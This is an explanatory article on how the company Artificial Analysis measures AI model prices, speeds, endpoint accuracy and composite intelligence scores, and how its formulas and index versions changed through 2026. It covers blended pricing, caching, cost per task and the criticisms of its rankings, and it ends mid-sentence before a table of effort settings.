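# Artificial Analysis: how it tracks AI model prices and intelligence per dollar

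## The firm and its measures of token price and output speed

Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI language models by price, speed and ability. George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith launched its website in January 2024. By September 2026 its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, listed 644 models, and people commonly used its charts to choose a model or to argue about how fast AI was getting cheaper.

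The firm's simple measures are what a company charges for a given amount of text and how quickly the text arrives. Others combine many tests into a single score, chiefly the Intelligence Index, a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100. Even the simple measures involve choices, and in 2026 the firm changed both its formula for an average price and its definition of speed. Price and speed figures from early 2026 may therefore not be directly comparable with those from the end of the year.

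### The firm and its independence

The site began as a side project. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis*, a January 2026 podcast interview, Hill-Smith recalls building a legal research assistant in 2023 and having to find the smallest model that could handle each stage of the program. Hardly anyone was testing models independently, and Hill-Smith knew of nobody who compared the results with cost and speed. The founders built a page that made this comparison and spent hundreds of dollars of their own money on the tests. They later joined AI Grant, the start-up programme of the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and by January 2026 the firm had just over 20 staff. Cameron, now chief product officer, was previously a strategy consultant, according to the Web Directions conference biography *George Cameron*.

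The public website is free. The firm earns its money by selling subscriptions to businesses that use AI and private benchmarking to companies that build it. Subscribers get standardised reports, for instance on whether to pay for a model by the token or lease chips and run it themselves. They also get the full version of the firm's quarterly industry survey, of which Artificial Analysis (2025) is the shorter free edition. Some of the companies that pay for benchmarking also appear in the public rankings. In November 2026 the firm also announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a new test. The education company DeepLearning.AI disclosed in *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* that its founder, Andrew Ng, is an investor in the firm.

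Artificial Analysis ranks companies that are also its customers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. The founders told Latent Space that "no one pays to be on the website" and that no commercial arrangement lies behind the public results. They also described a "mystery shopper" policy. Laboratories sometimes give the firm private access to a model, which might differ from the one ordinary customers get, so the firm opens accounts that don't carry its name and runs the same tests through them. Hill-Smith said no laboratory had objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either.

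The firm has since put these rules in writing. The integrity terms in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbid companies from detecting the firm's traffic and treating it differently, for example by sending it to reserved hardware or by serving fewer customers at once while a test runs. If the firm suspects a breach, it can withhold the results, delist the company or name it publicly.

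These precautions are reasonable protection against companies that try to game the tests. They do much less to keep commercial ties from affecting the firm's own decisions, such as which tests to include and how much weight to give them. That risk seems minor for prices and speeds, because list prices are public and anyone with an account can time a model, but the firm has far more discretion over the composite score.

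### Tokens, list prices and caching

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ. A provider is a company that sells access to a model over the internet, and an endpoint is one provider's hosted copy of that model. OpenAI both makes models and sells access to them. When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, dozens of providers may sell access to it at different prices.

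Providers publish list prices in dollars per million tokens, with one price for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model writes while working towards its answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

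In a long conversation or a task with many steps, much of the input is repeated, because each new request contains everything that came before. A provider can store its processing of that text and reuse it when the next request opens with exactly the same words. Input that the provider serves from this store is called a cache hit, and it is much cheaper. For GPT-6 Astra, cache hits cost $1 per million tokens, a 90% discount, while putting text into the store cost $12.50, or 25% more than ordinary input. The firm's guide, *Prompt Caching*, notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek cache automatically, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon require customers to set it up. Customers can therefore pay quite different amounts for the same traffic, depending on how carefully they wrote their software.

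### The blended price and its two ratios

With three or four prices per model, ranking is awkward, so the firm averages them into one blended price. For a long time it assumed three input tokens for every output token and took no account of caching. The formula in the older edition of its *Benchmarking Methodology* was:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4

The current formula assumes seven cache hits and two ordinary input tokens for every output token:

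blended price = 0.7 × cache-hit price + 0.2 × input price + 0.1 × output price

The firm appears to have made the change between March 2026, when its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* still used 3:1, and July, when the *Benchmarking Methodology* used 7:2:1.

For GPT-6 Astra at its launch prices, the old formula gives (3 × $10 + $50) ÷ 4 = $20.00. The new one gives 0.7 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $7.70, which is 62% lower even though OpenAI charges the same prices. A chart that joined old blended prices to new ones would show a large fall in AI prices caused entirely by the change in formula.

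No single conversion factor can correct such a chart, because the size of the drop depends on each model's discount for cache hits. GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z AI, costs $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output on Z AI's own service. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* page gives a blended price of $0.90, which is 58% below the $2.15 the old formula would give. The new formula also reflects cuts to the price of cached input, which the old one ignored. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than its predecessor, but the developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the price of cached input fell further, from $1 to $0.40. The blended price therefore falls by 24%, to $5.88, under the new formula, compared with 20%, to $16.00, under the old one.

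The new ratio is probably closer to how people now use these models, though any fixed ratio will be wrong for most individual customers. It implies that 78% of input comes from the cache. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found a share of about 96% for coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code over many steps. The share was 98% when a tool's result prompted the next step and 83% when a person did. Someone who sends unrelated one-off questions may get no cache hits.

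These differences affect the bill considerably. If a GPT-6 Astra customer still sends nine input tokens for every output token, the average price per million tokens is about $6.22 at a cache-hit rate of 96% and $14.00 with no caching. A customer who asks for long texts from short instructions, with as much output as input and no caching, pays $30.00. The formula also has no term for cache writes. If the provider charged all of the ordinary input in the 7:2:1 mix at the cache-write rate, the blended price would be $8.20 instead of $7.70. The blended price is a fair way to compare list prices under one assumed pattern of use, but it is a poor forecast of anyone's spending. It also doesn't account for some models writing several times as many tokens as others to do the same job.

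### Output speed and latency

The firm rewrote its speed test on 3 November 2026, in version 3.0.0 of its method. Until then, output speed meant the number of tokens per second after the first ones had arrived:

old output speed = (all tokens − tokens in the first batch) ÷ (time of last batch − time of first batch)

The clock now starts when the firm sends the request:

new output speed = all output tokens ÷ (time of last token − time of sending)

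A reply of 1,000 tokens that begins after 5 seconds and ends after 15 has a speed of roughly 100 tokens per second under the old definition and 67 under the new one. A provider with fast chips but a long queue used to look excellent on this measure and no longer does. Speeds from before and after November 2026 are not comparable.

The firm also measures two delays. Time to first token is the time from the request to the first output of any kind, which for many reasoning models is the start of the reasoning. Time to first answer token is the time from the request to the start of the answer, so it is a better guide to what a user experiences. On Z AI's own service, GLM-5.3 takes 78 seconds to begin its answer at the highest reasoning effort setting and 12 seconds at the lowest. The firm now times this delay on each request. It used to estimate the delay from a model's average number of reasoning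 tokens on 60 prompts, and assumed 2,000 tokens when it had no average.

Artificial Analysis runs the test every six hours (every three before November), or every 18 hours for models that their makers have replaced. The test covers four kinds of work: single requests with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of input, and a task in which the model uses tools over several turns. In each run, the firm sends every endpoint the same prompts, drawn from a large and varied set. It varies the prompts because of speculative decoding, a technique in which the system uses little compute to draft several tokens and the main model then checks them together. This technique generates predictable text faster, so a narrow set of prompts could overstate some providers' speed. The firm takes the median for each kind of work in each run, averages the medians over five days, and then averages the kinds of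 work with equal weight.

A request that fails on the provider's side because of an error, a timeout or a traffic limit now counts as a speed of zero, so the headline number partly measures reliability. It also depends somewhat on geography, since all the tests run from one Google data-centre region in the central United States. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this may favour some providers.

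The firm also changed the unit it uses for speed. It formerly recounted every model's output with one of OpenAI's tokenizers, so 100 tokens per second meant about the same amount of text for any model, while prices were per token of the model's own tokenizer. Since November it has used the token counts that providers report, for both speed and cost. This makes speed and price consistent and includes reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show. But the speeds of different models are now in different units. If one tokenizer splits a page into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,300, the second model will appear 30% faster when both deliver the page in the same time. At equal list prices, it will also cost 30% more per page. The firm's price and speed charts don't correct for this.

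### One model at many providers

The problem of units disappears when comparing providers of the same model. One example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives results for ten of the 15 providers in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as of 24 November 2026. Cost and time are for an average task in the Intelligence Index. Accuracy is relative to the same model on servers that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

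| Provider | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Seconds to first answer token | Failed requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.7% | 92% |
| SambaNova | $0.49 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 2.2% | 99% |
| Groq | $0.32 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.7% | 90% |
| Microsoft Azure | $0.35 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 0.8% | 97% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 0.0% | 78% |
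| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 11.9% | 100% |
| Amazon Bedrock | $0.35 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 3.4% | 104% |
| Together AI | $0.35 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 7.3% | 81% |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 31.6% | 98% |

At the extremes, faster service costs more. Cerebras, which designs its own chips, is about 12 times as fast as CoreWeave and about ten times as expensive. In between, price and speed are much less closely related. Together AI costs nearly three times as much per task as Crusoe, takes more than three times as long and is less accurate. DeepInfra has the second-lowest cost of all 15 providers, but almost a third of its requests failed. Failures count as zero speed, so they probably account for part of its 86-minute time.

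GLM-5.3 is a newer model with a larger market, with 28 endpoints from 24 providers on 29 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists blended prices from $0.12 at Multiverse Computing to $2.52 at Scaleway, a factor of 21. Supernova sold the model at two speeds. Its fast version took 5.6 minutes and cost $9.85 per task, while its standard version took 11.3 minutes and cost $2.22. Bitdeer AI offered most of that speed gain at the standard version's price, taking 6.6 minutes and charging $2.22 per task.

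Providers with the same list prices can also differ in cost per task. The maker of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weights model, charges $3 for input and $15 for output, a blended price of $2.31, and so do Baseten and Databricks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Databricks among the three cheapest providers per task, at $1.86, but not Baseten or the model's maker. This is probably because some providers find more of the repeated input in their caches.

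### Whether providers serve the same quality

A provider with a low price may be running a degraded version of the model. It may have quantized the model to save money, which means storing the parameters as less precise numbers, or made mistakes in the software that runs it. The firm found this problem in August 2025, when it ran one test of gpt-oss-120b across providers. Most scored 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3%, Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7%. Willison noticed that most of the top scorers seemed to be using the latest version of the same serving software.

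In August 2026 the firm turned this kind of check into a regular measure, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. It downloads a model's official weights, runs them on its own servers with the settings the model's maker recommends, and defines the result as 100%. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* of November 2026 lists the three tests that the firm also runs on each provider's endpoint: 500 tasks in which the model must call outside tools correctly (repeated 3 times), 250 hard academic questions (10 times), and 25 questions about long documents (25 times). The firm expresses each score as a percentage of the result on its own servers and averages the three percentages equally. Every final score has a 95% confidence interval, and the firm treats an endpoint as different from the reference only when the interval excludes 100%, so a score such as Amazon's 104% may be noise.

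The launch results in Artificial Analysis (2026) suggest that quantization is often not the main cause of lower scores. With GLM-5.2, the largest losses came from limits on output length, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The most restrictive endpoints got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the problem was how providers handled tool calls. Some endpoints scored 22% on that test, against 37% for the reference. Some also produced far less reasoning than the reference at the same setting. The later figures for GLM-5.3 are consistent with this. Both of Supernova's versions store numbers in four bits, half the precision of the firm's own copy, and both score 99%.

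Providers of the same model mostly serve the same thing, with some bad exceptions. Of the 25 GLM-5.3 endpoints that have a score, 22 are between 95% and 99%, and the other three are at 77%, 73% and 67%. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists all 11 Kimi K3 providers between 95% and 101%. Price does not reliably indicate which endpoints are bad. The least accurate GLM-5.3 endpoint is also the most expensive, at $34.52 per task, while Multiverse Computing charges $0.45 and scores 96%. Well-known providers can also score low, as Google does with 78% for gpt-oss-120b.

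Artificial Analysis picked harder questions to bring out differences between endpoints, so an accuracy score of 78% doesn't mean that an endpoint fails at a fifth of everyday work. Each accuracy score also comes from a particular date, and the provider may have fixed or introduced a fault since then, whereas the speeds are rolling averages. The firm calculates the minutes per task by dividing the model's usual number of output tokens by the endpoint's speed. An endpoint that cuts the reasoning short would therefore finish sooner than the figure suggests, but with a worse answer.

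## The Intelligence Index and the criticisms of it

In the weighted average that makes up the Intelligence Index, each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1:

Intelligence Index = 100 × (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … )

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for v5.0.1, the version of November 2026. They fall into four categories, each worth 25%.

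| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce the documents for 91 tasks in four simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Carry out 100 tasks based on long professional PDFs | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | 15% |
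| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Finish 70 scientific research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% |

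The scoring is strict, which helps explain why the best models are still far below 100. A model passes a Terminal-Bench task only if its work passes every check, and GDP.pdf gives no credit for an answer that misses even one criterion. AutomationBench-AA does give partial credit, so in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on it while fully completing only 41.6% of the workflows.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess that infers strength from head-to-head results. The firm combines ratings for the quality of the analysis and the presentation with the share of pass-or-fail criteria that a model meets. It then converts the overall rating:

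AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating in the v5 launch results, 1812. Its score is (1812 − 500) ÷ 2000 = 0.656, which contributes 9.8 index points at a weight of 15%. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which the firm fixes at 1000 as its reference, gets 0.25, or 3.75 points. When the firm adds a model, it freezes the rating that the index uses. Sebastian Raschka, who copies the scores into an online gallery of model architectures, warns that the rating on a model's page can change afterwards, so the published component scores may not add up to the official total.

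Small differences in the total mean little. VentureBeat reported that the firm estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for v4.0, based on repeated runs of certain models. That interval covers variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks. Each of the 40 physics problems is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 75 factual questions contribute through accuracy. If the physics problems are treated as a sample of research physics, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, or 0.8 index points. When v5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point, 58 to 57.

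### Version history

Artificial Analysis has replaced nearly all of the index since early 2025. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists the tests then in the index as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME and MATH-500. All of them used short questions or small programming problems. Only Humanity's Last Exam remains, in a revised form called HLE-Diamond. The table shows what the firm dropped or replaced. A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them.

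| Version | Date | Dropped or replaced | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2.1 | August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | None in the changelog |
| v4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Saturated |
| v4.1 | June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | IFBench saturated; harder, more realistic editions of the others |
| v4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Saturated |
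| v4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Harder coding tasks; broader business workflows with private tasks |
| v5.0 | October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | More private data; revised editions of the last two |

Versions 2.2 and 3.0, in August and September 2025, only added tests and changed weights. Revisions have since become more frequent, with the firm issuing eight numbered ones between June and November 2026, some of them minor. By late November, its page for the *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* referred to v5.0.2.

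### Comparing scores over time

The most common complaint is that scores from different versions are not comparable. When v4.0 replaced v3.0, the top score fell from 73 to about 50. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows the new leader, GPT-5.2, at 51. The score of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, fell further over several revisions. It was 54 under v4.0 in April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026), 42 under v4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 26 under v4.3 in September.

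As with the blended price, no single conversion factor would fix this. Between v4.0 and v4.1, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 12.

A blogger who writes as datamager examined the problem in August 2026, after noticing that the firm's top score had fallen from 69 to 61 in a year of rapid progress. Datamager recovered old leaderboards from four eras of the index through the Internet Archive and put the models on a single scale. The method came from school testing, where the SAT, an American university entrance exam, keeps its scores comparable even though its questions change every year. When a new version of the index added tests, old scores on datamager's scale stayed the same, while the firm's published scores changed by 30% on average and by up to 50%.

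Datamager's method freezes old scores by design, so the zero change is less impressive than it sounds. Datamager also remeasured frozen models with a new set of tests, which is a better check, and their scores stayed within 1%. The post gives few details of this check, and datamager had not published the code. The size of the shifts in the firm's own scores is easier to accept because it agrees with the falls above.

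The simplest reply is to compare models only within one version. The firm helps by running older models on new versions, but this takes time. On 2 November, six days after v5 came out, Raschka found v5 totals for only 15 of the 87 gallery models that had a page on the firm's site. Hard new tests also rank weak older models unreliably, because they all score close to zero and their order becomes partly random. When yaroslavvb applied v4.1 to models from 2023 and 2024 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the small model Solar Mini ranked above stronger ones such as Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B.

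Artificial Analysis has labelled some of its older scores as estimates, pending independent evaluation, and it is unclear how it arrived at them. Its data feed has not clearly marked them, so anyone who downloads the scores to plot a trend may be fitting the early years partly to estimates. Raschka's rules for copying scores still allowed for such estimates in November 2026. An analyst can check whether the trend holds without the oldest models.

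### The Progress Index and item response theory

In October 2026 the firm launched a separate scale, the Progress Index, which it says lets people compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together. The SAT and datamager's index use the same method.

The best-documented use of this method for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

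expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope measures how quickly scores rise with ability. Two tests in Epoch's data, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As ability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that level, but worse for models far above or below it.

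Suppose a model of ability 150 has been tested only on WeirdML, where it scored 59%, and a new test has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1. The model should score 18% on the new test, which would lower its simple average to 39%. Under item response theory, its ability estimate can stay at 150, because other models also score poorly on the new test and the fit therefore gives that test a high difficulty. This works only if enough models have been tested on both old and new tests.

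Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only test scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it gives every other model a 90% credible interval. Epoch AI explains that the numbers have no meaning on their own, but a gap of 10 points should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models that fail or pass almost everything. Epoch repeats the fit as new data arrive, so an old model's estimate can still change slightly, whereas datamager's estimate cannot.

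Artificial Analysis has published much less about how it fits its Progress Index. According to its *AI Trends* page, the index is an item response theory estimate across the firm's evaluations, and the charts show each model's best effort setting. The firm also uses the index to set the capability levels in its charts of falling prices. Its descriptions leave out the equation, the included tests, the reference models, the margins of error and whether old scores can change. The Progress Index is still better for comparisons over time than successive versions of the Intelligence Index, but outsiders can check Epoch's index much more easily.

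Both scales make the simplifying assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, at 67%, but scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Item response theory also cannot show whether a high score comes from ability or from training on the test.

### How the choice of tests moves the ranking

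Comparisons within one version avoid the problem of changing scales, but they still depend on which tests the firm chose. For example, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed across three versions within a week. On 3 September 2026, under v4.1.1, the firm reported "similar performance" for the two models, in a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The next day the firm released v4.2, in which Astra led by 4 points. By 9 September, under v4.3, Astra led by 6 points, 53 to 47.

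Two results account for about 4 of those 6 points. Astra beat Sol by 19 percentage points on the newly added Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is worth 1.9 index points at a 10% weight. Astra also had a lower hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one), at 51% against Sol's 92%, which is worth another 2 points at a 5% weight. The revisions also cut the weight of GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Astra did worse than Sol, from 20% to 10%. Version 5 dropped that test.

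When it announced v4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but that models were now improving so quickly that it needed an interim update. For v4.3, it said it was bringing forward changes already planned for v5, and that each one made the tests more realistic, harder to game or less saturated. These reasons fit the changes, although they leave a lot to judgement. In August, datamager had estimated that τ³-Banking and SciCode would keep separating the leading models until after 2028, but the firm had dropped both by the end of October.

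The gap between open-weights models and the best closed ones is even more sensitive to the index version. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points under v4.0, and the two were 12 points apart under v4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12 with v5. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The leader was 26 points ahead of the best model that people could download.

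HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new in v5, account for about 7 points of the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of questions can also widen a gap. For the CritPt subset, the firm removed 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Opus 5.5 beats Kimi K3.1 Pro by 16 percentage points on the remaining 40. If both models solved all 30 removed problems, their gap on the full set of 70 would be about 9 points.

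Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, had argued before these revisions that the index was a poor guide to this gap. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) objected that a single score hides too many error bars and weaknesses, and that an average can conceal a very different result on one test. Lambert bet that the index was "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier" and that open models were not really closer than before. Two months later, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) added that the industry changes what it tries to measure every 12 to 18 months. Leading American laboratories pay heavily for training tasks in each new area, and other companies, often Chinese ones, buy them later at a steep discount. An index of established tasks would then make the followers look closer than they are.

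Lambert's argument would predict the wider gap in v5, but the gap doesn't prove the argument, since a different choice of hard tests could have produced a different gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weights models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Stating the gap in months is more stable than stating it in index points, although the result still depends on Epoch's choice of tests.

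Lambert admits he sees no obvious way to improve the index and recommends reporting tests separately instead. Artificial Analysis already publishes the separate scores, so readers can apply their own weights. This is worth doing because, at the launch of v5, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests and five other models led the remaining six. It also helps to check the effort setting, because Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46.

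### Public and private tests

If questions and answers are public, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. The firm has responded mainly by raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from 20% in v4.1 to 40% in v4.2, 45% in v4.3 and 60% in v5. In v5 these are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf make up the public 40%.

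Private tests make it much harder to memorise answers, but they don't prevent developers from training on similar tasks. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up wherever someone can build a training environment that resembles a test in the index. The firm also publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so developers know roughly what to imitate. When the firm tests a closed model through the developer's service, the developer receives the private questions but not the answers.

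Keeping test questions private also makes the index harder to check, because outsiders cannot look through the full sets for mistakes. The firm itself wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up half of the private share. It has had to fix errors, correcting ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience for v1.1 and regrading every model on CritPt for v5.0.1.

It is hard to tell how much training on public tests has distorted the scores. If open-weights models owed their position mainly to such training, they should do relatively well on the public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two tests on which it trails most, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are also public.

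### Tests graded by language models

Language models do at least part of the grading in five of the nine tests, and those five carry 60% of the weight. Programs grade the other four. A grading model may score answers from its own model family too highly.

For AA-Briefcase the firm uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce this bias. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview check submissions against the pass-or-fail criteria. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of submissions for their analysis and presentation. The firm assigns each check or comparison to only one judge, and balances the number each judge receives. It always gives a particular pass-or-fail check to the same judge so that every model faces the same standard. A Claude model therefore still has a Claude judge in about a third of its comparisons. When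 the firm calculates the ratings, it also allows for how reliable each judge has been in the past.

A single small OpenAI model judges each of the other four tests, which make up 45% of the index. GPT-5.6 Luna grades AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, and GPT-6 Luna helps to grade FrontierCode. The grading method reduces the risk of favouritism. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the judge only decides whether an answer matches the correct one. On GDP.pdf, it checks one criterion at a time without knowing which model wrote the answer. FrontierCode leaves more room for opinion, but it also includes ordinary software tests.

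The firm chose GPT-5.6 Luna to grade answers to academic questions after comparing its grades with human graders'. Luna replaced three older graders in v4.1.1, in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same, so the choice of grader seems to have mattered much less than the choice of tests.

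## Cost per task and intelligence per dollar

Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs, because models differ in how much they write. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an average Intelligence Index task cost $3.26 with Astra at its highest effort setting, only about 1.6 times as much as with Sol. On the firm's separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding programs, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and cost about 15% more.

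The cost per task can rise even when token prices fall. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. But the new model generated 275 million output tokens on the index, compared with 110 million for the old one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a cost per task of $26.54, while its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $10.85.

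### How the firm calculates cost per task

Artificial Analysis runs each test in the index and counts the tokens of every type: ordinary input, cache hits, cache writes and output, including reasoning. It multiplies each count by its price, using either the model maker's own rate or the median across providers. The sum is the cost of the test. By the definition Artificial Analysis now uses, the firm then divides by the number of tasks in the test and averages the tests with the same weights as in the score:

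cost per task = weight₁ × (cost of test₁ ÷ tasks in test₁) + weight₂ × (cost of test₂ ÷ tasks in test₂) + …

The weights greatly affect the average cost per task. Of the 5,156 tasks in v5's nine tests, 3,000 are short factual questions, which would dominate an unweighted average. In July 2026, one AA-Briefcase task cost $17.79 with Claude Opus 5 at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At that price, the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks would add $2.67 to a weighted average and $0.31 to an unweighted one.

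When Artificial Analysis announced the measure in June 2026, it described a plain average, the total cost divided by the number of tasks. By 24 July, its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* labelled the measure a "weighted average". The June wording may have been a simplification, since the published cost of GPT-5.5 was $0.99 in both June and mid-July.

The current cost-per-task figures can't be plain averages. GPT-6 Astra used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens in v5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Even if OpenAI had charged its highest input rate, the one for cache writes, on all of that input, the total would have been about $23,700. That is $4.60 for each of the 5,156 tasks, below the published figure of $6.24.

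Before June 2026 the firm's main measure of this kind was the cost to run the whole index, which it still publishes. It first drew attention when reasoning models appeared. DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb* put the cost of testing OpenAI's o1 at $2,767, compared with $109 for GPT-4o, which did not reason before answering. The firm had spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others. A later DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, shows that using fewer tokens doesn't always make a model cheaper to test. Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and cost $1,498 to test, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859. The whole-index figure is limited as a measure because it rises whenever the firm adds questions, and few readers need to know the price of a complete test run.

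The firm introduced time per task alongside cost per task. The measure counts only the time a model spends generating tokens, so a user whose task involves slow software would wait longer. Among leading models in June, it ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 took about twice as long as the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 because it generated more tokens. By November, under a harder index, Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes.

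### Reading the chart of score against cost

The firm plots each model's index score against its cost per task, with cost on a logarithmic axis. A dotted Pareto line joins the models with the best trade-offs between the two. A model is left off the line if another scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows that for every effort setting of Terra, the middle of OpenAI's three models in that family, some setting of Sol or Luna offered a better combination of score and cost.

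The chart plots each effort setting as a separate point, and the settings of one model can be further apart than models from different companies. When v5 launched, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points for $0.98 per task at low effort and 58 points for $10.04 at max effort. GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort scored 55 points for $1.27, which was 3 points below Opus 5.5 at max effort for about an eighth of the cost.

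The gains from extra effort usually shrink towards the top. Artificial Analysis lists these figures for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, under v5:

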